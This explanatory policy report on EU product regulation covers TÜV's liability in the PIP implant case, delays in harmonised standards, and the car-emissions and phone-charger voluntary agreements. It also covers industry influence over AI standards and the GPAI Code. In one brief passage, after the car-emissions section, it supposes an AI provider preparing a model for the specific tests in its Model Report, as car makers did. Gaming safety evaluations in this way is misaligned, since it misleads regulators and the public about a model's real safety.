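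PIP went bankrupt in 2010. An appeal court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2016, partly for defrauding the inspector, TÜV. The women could not get compensation from a bankrupt manufacturer, so thousands of them sued TÜV.

### Was the inspector at fault?

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

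On 16 February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty under the directive to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients can claim compensation.

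The Court only interpreted the directive and returned the case to the German judges, so DW misread the ruling when it reported that the Court had found TÜV not responsible. Four months later, the German judges rejected Schmitt's claim, finding no reason in the facts she had submitted to think that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

The French courts took much longer and ended up on the other side.

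| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon | Liable to 1,599 women, with interim damages of about €3,000 each |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| January 2017 | Toulon | Liable, in a new case with more than 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation (highest civil court) | 2015 judgment overturned and new trial ordered |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable |
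| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Liable, and the 2006 starting date overturned |

In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), France's Cour de cassation held that PIP's orders for raw materials, which TÜV's auditors had checked themselves, should have been enough to prompt an unannounced visit. PIP had hidden its purchases of industrial silicone, but the orders showed that it bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made, and none at all in 2004.

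The auditors had also recorded serious and repeated departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, safety reporting and complaint handling. They played these down in their final reports and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The court added that TÜV's French subsidiary, which supplied auditors, had grown steadily closer to the manufacturer.

Comparing the materials PIP bought with the implants it made took only basic arithmetic. TÜV needed no special powers or medical knowledge to notice that a company buying no approved silicone could not be filling its implants with it. In TÜV's defence, PIP set out to deceive it, and the German appeal court observed that PIP had also fooled the French public authorities. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen add that certification isn't meant to detect fraud and depends largely on companies being willing to follow the rules.

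The Cour de cassation also allowed compensation for women outside the EU, reasoning that people there also trust the CE mark. In two rulings in 2024, it again held that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025). This penalty for poor inspection was effective in the end but extremely slow. The final ruling on liability came 13 years after the fraud was discovered, and thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way.

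### What changed for medical devices

The EU replaced the directive in 2017 with a regulation that includes nearly everything Schmitt had said TÜV should have done. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and take samples of the product. They must also check that the manufacturer's use of raw materials matches its output, a check that would have exposed PIP in 2004. The regulation also sets stricter requirements for notified bodies' independence and expertise, and for how member states supervise them. It still has no rules on when notified bodies must compensate patients.

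One surprise visit in five years isn't many. At that rate, TÜV would have made about two during PIP's fraud, though even one might have exposed it if the inspectors had taken samples. Manufacturers also still choose their inspectors, so an inspector known for being difficult can lose customers.

The AI Act has no notified bodies for GPAI models, but a regulator or outside evaluator could repeat TÜV's mistake. A company's safety framework resembles a quality system, and they could confirm that it is complete and well organised without learning whether the model is safe. They could check the company's claims by comparing the tests described in its Model Report with its computing logs, or by rerunning a few of the tests on the released model.

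### Stricter checks on the standards themselves

While the PIP cases were in progress, the Court of Justice also changed the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, sued its supplier Irish Asphalt under Irish sales law after floors and ceilings cracked in a youth centre it had built with the supplier's material. Irish Asphalt argued that a harmonised standard determined whether the material was acceptable, and that this standard was EU law and overrode Irish law. In October 2016 the Court agreed that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them and following them is voluntary.

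The judgment made the Commission more responsible for what the standards contain. If a committee's text becomes part of EU law when the Commission cites it, the Commission has to make sure the text fits the legislation. *The European Standardisation System at a Crossroads* (2023), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the Commission was already tightening its supervision and that the judgment encouraged it to go further. In 2018 the Commission took over management of the consultants who review standards. Ernst & Young now supplies them under contract, and they examine the technical content much more closely.

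Only 27.58% of the consultants' assessments of standards were positive, according to Commission figures that CERRE cites. The consultants also assess drafts, so a negative assessment doesn't mean that a standard failed for good. In CERRE's own data on ETSI, which writes standards for telecommunications, the Commission had cited almost all of the standards started before 2015, usually within a few years of publication. It had cited slightly more than half of those started later, and a later standard that had waited 18 months had little chance of ever being cited.

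DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) attributes significant delays to the procedures that followed the James Elliott judgment. DIGITALEUROPE represents the technology industry and would naturally prefer easier approval. The new checks can't explain all of the delay, because the Commission already had a backlog of 596 uncited standards in 2017, the year before it reformed the consultancy system. It had nearly cleared that backlog by December 2021. The median wait between delivery and citation also fell, from 238 days in 2018 to 108 in 2021.

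It is unknown whether the stricter checks have made products safer. The low approval rate could mean that the Commission used to accept poor standards, or that its consultants now reject good ones. CERRE leans towards the second view because one consultant's opinion isn't obviously better than a committee's, but it had no access to individual assessments. The Commission's 2025 evaluation lists recurrent quality problems in draft standards among the causes of delay, but the Commission is defending its own procedure. Neither account is decisive without the assessments themselves.

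The Court went further on 5 March 2024, when it ruled that the public's interest in reading standards that form part of EU law outweighed the standards bodies' copyright. The non-profit Public.Resource.Org had brought the case after the Commission refused to give it four harmonised standards. Standards bodies sell their standards, and CEN and CENELEC get a significant part of their revenue this way. By March 2025 the Commission had received around 350 requests for access, covering about 500 standards.

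This judgment is more about access than approval. It probably helps safety a little, because outsiders can criticise a standard only if they can read it. It could also reduce the income of the bodies that write the standards. The GPAI Code has been free to read since its publication.

### Six years for a standard

A harmonised standard takes six years on average, including three for drafting and reaching consensus, according to the Commission's evaluation. The Commission accepts that the checks introduced after the court rulings were necessary but says they made the process more burdensome. Most of the standards now cited are more than five years old, which matters for anything connected to the internet but may not matter much for a ladder.

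Cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones and baby monitors, were due to apply from August 2024. The harmonised standards weren't ready, so the Commission postponed the rules to August 2025. It recognised the standards in January 2025, with restrictions. For instance, a product that follows the standards but lets its owner choose not to set a password isn't presumed to comply with the rules.

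The same thing happened with the AI Act, on a larger scale. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman. The standards were to cover high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to perform surgery. By October 2025 several drafts were so late that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, which included asking a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

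CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026), more than three years after the request. The Commission then reviews the text before deciding whether to cite it.

The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or, for some systems, 2 August 2027. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would depend on when standards and the bodies that assess conformity were ready. The Digital Omnibus then moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The late standards had helped give companies 12 to 16 more months without the duties. Some of the companies that benefit from a delay also have staff on the committees that write the standards,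 which gives them an incentive to let the standards run late.

The duties on general-purpose AI models began on time in August 2025, and providers could rely on a code for them. A code is much faster to write than a standard, and this speed may be the greatest advantage of using a code for AI.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the current one on standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The Commission aims to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*), though even four years is a long time in AI. It would set clearer deadlines, let other organisations contribute, and clarify when it may use "common specifications", a substitute for standards that aren't ready.

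### Has anyone requested standards for GPAI models?

Harmonised standards and private inspectors have apparently not kept products safe. Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems without undue delay. It also mentions requests covering the duties on GPAI models, including those with systemic risk, but only "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), which the Commission can read as permission to wait.

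The European Commission has asked for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and those now in development focus specifically on high-risk systems, according to its *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the general-purpose AI (GPAI) Code in practice before starting on standards for GPAI models. He warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

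That date looks optimistic. If the Commission made a request in early 2027 and the work took the usual six years, the standards would arrive in 2033. If it took the proposed four years, they would arrive in 2031.

### Can a standard work without settled measurement methods?

Some standards don't require anyone to measure risk because they describe a procedure, such as how to keep records or whom to inform after an incident. The AI standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted in July 2026, which covers a company's quality management, is one example. For general-purpose AI models, committees could draw on existing practice in other industries to write similar standards on protecting a model from theft, reporting incidents and documenting tests.

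A standard with a pass mark is much harder to write. Experts need to agree on what to measure, how to measure it so that two laboratories get similar results, and which result is safe enough. They could agree on all of this for silicone, but for an AI model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, they have tests and no common method. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Christoph notes that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and that an international network of governments is still developing shared ways to evaluate them.

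Even if better measurement led everyone to agree on the probability that a model would contribute to a disaster, someone would still have to decide what probability is acceptable. The European Ombudsman similarly notes that CEN and CENELEC have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones in the high-risk standards. A committee of engineers has no obvious authority to make those discretionary choices on the public's behalf.

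If standards for everything, including risk assessment, were procedural, a company would comply by having a documented method, whatever the method found. PIP also had an approved quality system. The code already has this weakness, but a standard would make it worse, because the presumption of conformity would help protect a company whose evaluation was superficial.

Waiting to write a standard also has a drawback, because in the meantime each company chooses its own tests and outsiders can't easily compare the results. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised methods, but methods rarely become standard without a deliberate effort. A modest standard could help by specifying what companies report about each test: the model version, how long the testers worked, what tools they had and how many attempts they made. It wouldn't need a pass mark,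 and it would produce some of the comparable data that a later standard would need.

It is therefore sensible for the Commission to wait on standards for acceptable risk, but less so for security, incident reporting and test documentation. If it starts with those three, it should state in its request that providers can still rely on the code for subjects that a standard does not cover, because the Act does not make this clear.

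## When do industry promises hold, and when did the EU replace them with law?

Companies tend to keep a voluntary promise when it costs them little, or when outsiders can see them breaking it and can do something about it. In 1998 European car makers promised to cut the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars by a quarter, and they achieved about three quarters of that cut. In 2009 phone makers promised a common charger. Nearly all of them adopted it, but Apple kept a different connector, which the agreement's wording allowed. The EU replaced both promises with law, about two years after the failure was evident for cars and about eight years after it was evident for chargers.

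Emissions on the road barely fell in the car law's first decade, even though official emissions fell more than twice as fast once the law was coming. The official figures therefore seem to overstate how much better binding rules work than promises.

### What the car makers promised

The European car makers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The average in 1995 was 186 g, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009, and the three associations' members together sold about 90% of the EU's cars. Transport & Environment's *European Parliament and Member States Reach Agreement on Cars and CO2* (2008) says the promise followed an aggressive lobbying campaign against legislation. Transport & Environment campaigns for cleaner transport, so it is not a neutral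 source.

The promise was well designed in that it set a numerical target and a deadline. The European Commission praised this at the time as a "clearly quantified" objective, and officials could check progress against the registration records of new cars. But each association's target applied to its members collectively, so a maker of heavy cars could leave the effort to its rivals.

The table compares the European makers' results with a straight line from 186 g in 1995 to 140 g in 2008. The results come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

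| Year | European makers' average (g/km) | Straight line to the target (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 168.3 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 161.2 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 154.2 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 147.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140.0 |

The makers were almost on course in 2000. A small shortfall in 2002 didn't prove much, since new models take years to develop and the savings might have come later. But between 2004 and 2006 the average fell by only 1 g, which left almost 20 g to cut in two years.

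The Japanese and Korean makers came much closer to their target, with 142.6 g and 141.8 g in 2009, but this was mostly luck. All three groups were within about 2 g of each other in 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations had an extra year, until 2009, when the financial crisis pushed buyers towards smaller cars.

### The law that replaced the promise

In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the EU would miss its longer-term goal of 120 g by 2012 without further measures, and said it would propose a law. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) followed in April 2009 and set an average of 130 g for new cars. It also gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, which corrected the main weakness of the industry's promise.

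The target applied to the cleanest 65% of a manufacturer's cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. For every car it sold, a manufacturer above its target had to pay €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 5 g would have owed €235 per car, or €235 million. From 2019 the rate was €95 for every gram, so the same miss would have cost €475 million.

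The regulation also contained generous concessions. Manufacturers could pool their results, small ones could apply for easier targets, and a very low-emission car counted as 3.5 cars in the first two years. Transport & Environment dismissed the law as a postponement of the 2008 target. The criticism was reasonable, because the industry had promised 140 g by 2008 and now had until 2015 to reach 130 g.

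The industry met the new target easily. New cars averaged 119.5 g in 2015, 8% below the target, according to the European Environment Agency's *Monitoring CO2 emissions from new passenger cars and vans in 2015* (2016). Only Aston Martin and Ferrari had to pay fines for that year.

### Did emissions fall faster after the law?

On the official figures, they clearly did. The average for all new cars fell from 186 g in 1995 to 153.6 g in 2008 and 119.5 g in 2015. The yearly rate of decline is:

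- before the law, 1 − (153.6 / 186)^(1/13), or about 1.5% a year;
- after it, 1 − (119.5 / 153.6)^(1/7), or about 3.5% a year.

Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, found a similar change, with improvement rising from about 1% a year until 2007 to 3% a year from 2008 to 2017. They work mainly at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. The 2015 edition calls the switch from voluntary to mandatory targets "a direct cause" of the improvement.

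But these figures come from a laboratory test designed in the 1970s. Tietge and colleagues compared the official results with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars and found that the cars emitted 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and 39% more in 2017, with little change in the gap after 2015. The European Court of Auditors (2024), in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars*, cites the ICCT's figure of 17% for 2009. Raising the official averages by this gap gives a rough estimate of emissions on the road.

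| Year | Official average (g/km) | Gap | Estimate for the road (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 169.7 | 8% | 183 |
| 2009 | 145.7 | 17% | 170 |
| 2015 | 119.5 | 39% | 166 |

On this estimate, road emissions fell by about 0.9% a year between 2001 and 2009, mostly under the voluntary promise, and by about 0.4% a year between 2009 and 2015, under the law. If the gap in 2015 was 42%, as ICCT (2016) first estimated, the total fall between 2009 and 2015 was less than 1 g. The auditors similarly found that official emissions fell by 16% between 2009 and 2019 but road emissions by less than 7%.

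The auditors blame the manufacturers for focusing on the laboratory result and exploiting loopholes in the test to improve it. The fine depended on that result, so a gram saved only in the laboratory was worth as much to manufacturers as a gram saved on the road, and was probably cheaper to achieve.

The law may still have kept road emissions from rising by pushing for more efficient engines, since new cars became about 10% heavier and 25% more powerful between 2011 and 2022. The gap had also been growing before 2009, so some of the slowdown might have happened anyway.

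### What else reduced emissions?

Even on the official figures, several other causes make the law look more effective than it was. The European Parliament (2010) recorded that the 3.3% fall in 2008, before the law passed, was then the largest since monitoring began. The 2009 fall was larger, at about 5%. The Commission attributes part of both falls to the financial crisis and to national schemes that paid people to scrap old cars. Manufacturers may also have started preparing for the regulation once they expected it, in which case the law contributed to reductions made before it passed.

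The "before" period already includes the 2008 fall. Starting the second calculation from the 2009 average excludes the 2009 fall as well, and the official decline is still about 3.2% a year. But by 2010 more than half of the member states had also linked car taxes to CO2, and the European Environment Agency names such taxes and incentives as a reason buyers in some countries moved to more efficient cars. High oil prices in 2008 and from 2011 to 2014 also made efficient cars more attractive.

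Nobody can subtract these effects precisely from EU averages. The law was probably the largest cause of the faster fall in official emissions, because taxes and fuel prices wouldn't explain why nearly every manufacturer's emissions were below its own target. The law had at most a small effect on actual emissions before 2020.

That changed when the EU tightened the target and the test. A more realistic laboratory test closed about half the gap, and since 2021 new cars have carried meters that record the fuel they use. A target of 95 g applied from 2020, and road emissions then began to fall steadily as electric cars' share of new registrations grew from 2.2% in 2019 to 13.5% in 2022. Purchase subsidies also helped. Fines totalled about €20 million for 2013 to 2019 and almost €500 million for 2020 alone, though the auditors estimate that the concessions saved manufacturers up to €13 billion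 that year.

An AI provider could game its tests as the car makers did, by preparing a model for the particular tests in its Model Report. This could improve the results without making the model any safer in use. Car regulators needed independent data from the road to discover how large the problem was. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that the provider didn't select, drawn from deployed models.

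### The charger agreement and its adaptor clause

In 2009 mobile phones sold in the EU used more than 30 types of charger. The Commission asked the industry for a voluntary commitment "so as to avoid legislation", according to EUbusiness' *EU harmonisation of mobile phone chargers* (2009). Fourteen companies eventually signed, including Apple, Nokia and Motorola. They agreed to make new phones that could exchange data work with a common charger based on the Micro-USB connector.

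The text, *MoU regarding Harmonisation of a Charging Capability for Mobile Phones* (2009), runs to six pages and left companies several ways out:

- A phone with a different socket complied if its manufacturer made an adaptor available.
- If a relevant innovation wasn't yet reflected in the agreement, a company could sell phones that didn't comply.
- Any company could withdraw at any time with immediate effect.

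The agreement created no monitoring body or penalties, but it largely met its own goals. *Study on the Impact of the MoU on Harmonisation of Chargers* (Vencovsky, Fleet and colleagues, 2014), prepared for the Commission, estimated that compliant models rose from 80% of data-enabled phone sales in 2011 to 99% in 2013. Manufacturers that hadn't signed also appear to have adopted Micro-USB.

The 99% includes phones that complied only because an adaptor was on sale, and the vast majority of their owners never bought one. Apple could therefore meet its commitment and keep its own connector, Lightning, even though its customers still needed a different cable. The Commission found it hard to complain because no company had broken the agreement.

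The agreement reduced the number of connector types from more than 30 to two, according to a note by the European Commission (2020), or to three, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021). The counts seem to differ over whether Micro-USB and its successor, USB-C, are separate types. Either way, the agreement made it much easier to borrow a charger.

The environmental benefit was much smaller. If all phones use the same charger, people don't need a new one with every phone. But the signatories had promised only to make chargers compatible, not to stop including them, and only 0.02% of the phones shipped between 2011 and 2013 came without one. Vencovsky and colleagues estimate that the agreement saved 400 to 1,300 tonnes of raw materials in those years because people bought fewer spare chargers.

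### From the adaptor to the 2022 directive

The agreement expired in 2014 after two extensions, and negotiations for a new one dragged on. In DigitalEurope's *Memorandum of Understanding on the future common charging solution for smartphones* (2018), the industry described the first agreement as "highly effective" and offered a successor based on USB-C. But a cable with USB-C at one end and a company's own connector at the other would have complied, so Apple could have kept using its own connector.

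The Commission had already found early drafts of this offer unsatisfactory. Members of the European Parliament complained that "vetoes of strong market players" were shaping the result. When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the company with the most to lose can hold out for an exception. Apple had a commercial reason to hold out. According to the impact assessment, proprietary cables sell for more than standard ones, and a company's own connector can tie customers to its accessories.

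The Commission proposed a law in September 2021. The resulting directive, adopted on 23 November 2022, required phones, tablets, cameras and various other portable devices to have a USB-C port from 28 December 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Radio Equipment Directive*.

A law requiring a particular connector may discourage companies from developing a better one. The innovation clause in the 2009 agreement reflected this concern, and writing Micro-USB into law just before USB-C arrived would have been a mistake. Some delay was therefore reasonable, but the EU took much longer than necessary to find out that Apple wasn't going to change voluntarily.

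### How long the EU waited

The date when failure became evident is partly a matter of judgement. For cars, the best date is February 2007, when the Commission announced that it would legislate. For chargers, it is 2014, when the agreement expired. By then, the Commission's study had described the adaptor problem.

| | Cars | Chargers |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 1998 | 2009 |
| Failure evident | 2007 | 2014 |
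| Law adopted | 2009 | 2022 |
| Law applies in full to cars or phones | 2015 | End of 2024 |
| From evident failure to law | 2 years | 8 years |
| From evident failure to full application to cars or phones | 8 years | 10 years |

Other start dates are defensible. The problem was visible in the car data by 2005, and counting from then makes the wait for a law four years. For chargers, the wait is also about four years if the 2018 offer is treated as a serious attempt and the count starts there.

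The EU moved from a voluntary agreement to law faster for car emissions than for chargers, partly because climate change matters more than incompatible chargers. The numerical target also helped, because car makers could not dispute that 152 g of CO2 per km missed the target of 140 g. The charger agreement set no such target, and under its own definition almost every manufacturer had complied.

In both cases, around 16 years passed between the industry's promise and the date when a law fully applied to the same products. Providers of AI models already have a legal duty, so the Commission wouldn't have to wait for new legislation if they broke the GPAI Code, but it would have to wait if the duty itself turned out to be too weak.

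### What research on voluntary programmes has found

Two cases can't show when promises work in general, but researchers have studied much larger numbers of companies. Most of these studies are about pollution, where official data let researchers compare companies that joined a programme with similar ones that didn't.

The best-known study is by King and Lenox (2000), *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The American chemical industry's association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt a set of environmental and safety practices, but no outsider checked whether they did, and the association didn't punish those that failed to. King and Lenox used the US government's register of toxic releases to follow members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. Members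 improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join.

That last finding suggests that some companies joined to improve their reputation without doing the work. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found an even worse result with later data. Plants owned by members increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

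Programmes with outside checks have a better record. Under ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental impact, an independent auditor must certify that a company follows the standard. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certified American facilities complied better with air pollution law than similar uncertified ones. The audits are a likely reason, though companies willing to pay for an auditor may also be better managed in ways the data don't capture.

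*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) is the most relevant study to the GPAI Code because it covers promises backed by a law. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn which of those that committed to police themselves later complied better. Heavily inspected facilities were more likely to follow through. Facilities with poor compliance records and those that had committed under an explicit threat of penalties were less likely to do so.

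*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) presents case studies of the European plastics and paper industries in which the threat of legislation was an important reason for companies to negotiate voluntary agreements. The charger agreement fits this well, since the Commission openly offered it as a way to avoid a law.

Later reviews are broadly consistent with these results. Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2013), in *Voluntary agreements between government and business*, concluded that the most effective agreements had substantial disincentives for staying out and sanctions for non-compliance. McCarthy and Morling (2015), in *Using Regulation as a Last Resort*, assessed more than 150 voluntary schemes and found that over 80% performed poorly on at least one measure, such as ambition or participation. They wrote for the RSPB, a British conservation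 charity that favours regulation, and the 80% figure may include schemes that did well on other measures.

### Which conditions matter most?

Four conditions recur in this research and in the two EU cases: a credible threat, a measurable target, outside checks and few free riders. None is enough by itself. The carmakers' promise had a precise target and official data, and it covered about 90% of the market, but it carried no consequence for any particular company and fell short.

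The studies' findings differ most on threats. Héritier and Eckert found that threats help, while Short and Toffel found that companies threatened with penalties were less likely to keep their commitments. Both results can be true because they concern different stages. A threat of legislation can get an industry to negotiate commitments, but a company that signs only to escape a penalty may do as little as possible afterwards. The threats also differ, since Héritier and Eckert studied the threat of a new law for a whole industry, and Short and Toffel studied the threat of a fine for one facility.

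Free riders sometimes matter less than the theory predicts. Phone makers outside the charger agreement adopted Micro-USB anyway, because a common connector becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. A company that cuts emissions, by contrast, pays for the cleaner engine while everyone shares the benefit, so each company gains by leaving the work to others.

Whether companies keep a promise therefore also depends on how much it costs them. Most phone makers gave up little by switching connectors, but the one with a profitable connector of its own kept it. The GPAI Code contains both cheap and expensive promises. Sending the AI Office a document on time costs little, while delaying a profitable model because its risks are too high could cost a company a lot of money and lose it customers to a competitor. Signatories will probably keep the cheap promises with little supervision. For the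 expensive ones, Short and Toffel's results suggest that frequent inspections would work better than a large fine that companies rarely expect to face.

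## Who wrote the rules, and did industry capture them?

Independent experts wrote the GPAI Code, but AI companies had better access to them than other participants did. Companies and consultancies also make up roughly half of the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. Some duties became weaker between drafts of the Code, while others became stronger. Capture is most plausible in the treatment of risks to fundamental rights, but the AI Act's own wording may explain that change just as well as lobbying does.

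### Three meanings of capture

People who complain of capture may mean that most of the people drafting the rules come from industry, that industry gets the text it wants, or that the public ends up worse off, and each claim needs different evidence.

Showing that most participants represent industry requires a list of them with their employers and, for consultants, their clients. It also requires attendance records, since a member who never attends has little effect.

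Showing that industry's text prevails requires comparing its dated requests with successive drafts. A match isn't conclusive, because the drafters may have had their own reasons for the wording, or other groups may have asked for it too. The comparison also misses anything the drafters left out from the start because they expected companies to refuse it. Drafters of a voluntary code have a particular reason to do this, since they want companies to sign.

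Harm to the public is the hardest part of regulatory capture to show. Suppose a company asks the drafters to delete a monthly report, and they agree. The public loses nothing if nobody would have read the report, but it loses a great deal if officials would have used it to spot a dangerous model. Capture requires both influence and harm, so the presence of many company staff during drafting is only a reason to look for evidence of both.

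### Who sits on the standards committee?

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write AI standards. It now works on high-risk systems, but it would be the obvious body to write standards for GPAI models if the Commission asked for them. CEN and CENELEC don't publish its membership.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, therefore made its own count in *Bias baked in* (2025) and identified 143 members.

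| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

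The group used a rough method. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom those people had named, and couldn't confirm every membership. Consultants may be easier to find this way than civil servants, because they can win business by advertising a seat on the committee, though the group saw no reason to suspect bias. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, put it at more than 300. The group therefore found at most about 70% of the members, and possibly fewer than half.

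The national committees offer better evidence, because some countries publish their membership lists. In *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Kroet (2025) reported that corporate interests held 56% of the seats in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. These committees matter because national delegations vote on the standards, while the four EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote.

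The European Commission has given conflicting accounts of whether most of the experts came from industry. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. The results are on a members-only platform, and the Commission didn't give a response rate.

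Both counts could be right. If the consultants called themselves independents, 62% of Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample would count as not coming from companies. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because consultants don't have to disclose their clients.

CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public, for example through a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules keep working documents inside the organisation, but each finished draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone from a member country can comment without joining a national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates. This is a real opportunity, but it comes after the committee has made most of the basic choices.

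### Whose text did the committee adopt?

Headcounts don't show who does the writing. A member of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people write the standards. Another expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands together and voice similar opinions, then realising that they had the same line manager. Both accounts are anonymous, but the second is plausible because a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. However, the organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

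Smaller companies also complain about the committees. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) found an imbalance of participation and influence. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association, so this criticism doesn't come only from opponents of the industry.

The largest companies did not get what they wanted in the best-documented dispute. According to an expert on the committee, American technology companies pushed for an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee then went through the text line by line and departed from it where necessary.

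*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the Commission cited the resulting European standard on 14 October 2026, the first it had cited for the AI Act. The dispute had delayed the start of work by over a year, and the delay in standards then helped to justify postponing the duties on high-risk systems. The companies may therefore have benefited from the dispute even though they lost it.

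Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require disclosure and bar conflicts of interest. The Commission refused, arguing that such rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against banning company staff, but not against publishing their names and employers.

The European Ombudsman closed the group's complaint in November 2026. She found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways to make the process more transparent. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision, so it doesn't settle whether industry captured the standards. The Commission has at least avoided one conflict of interest by reviewing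 AI standards with its own staff instead of using Ernst & Young, which has people on the committee.

### How the experts drafted the code

The GPAI Code was drafted more openly. The Commission appointed 13 experts to chair the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They led four working groups from September 2024. One group wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the safety chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute.

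Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia could comment. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed on 10 July 2025. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that the chairs delayed the third draft by about a month to take account of feedback and make the text legally robust.

Providers of GPAI models also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other participants couldn't attend. This was a large advantage, because a two-hour plenary divided equally among 1,000 people gives each of them about seven seconds to speak.

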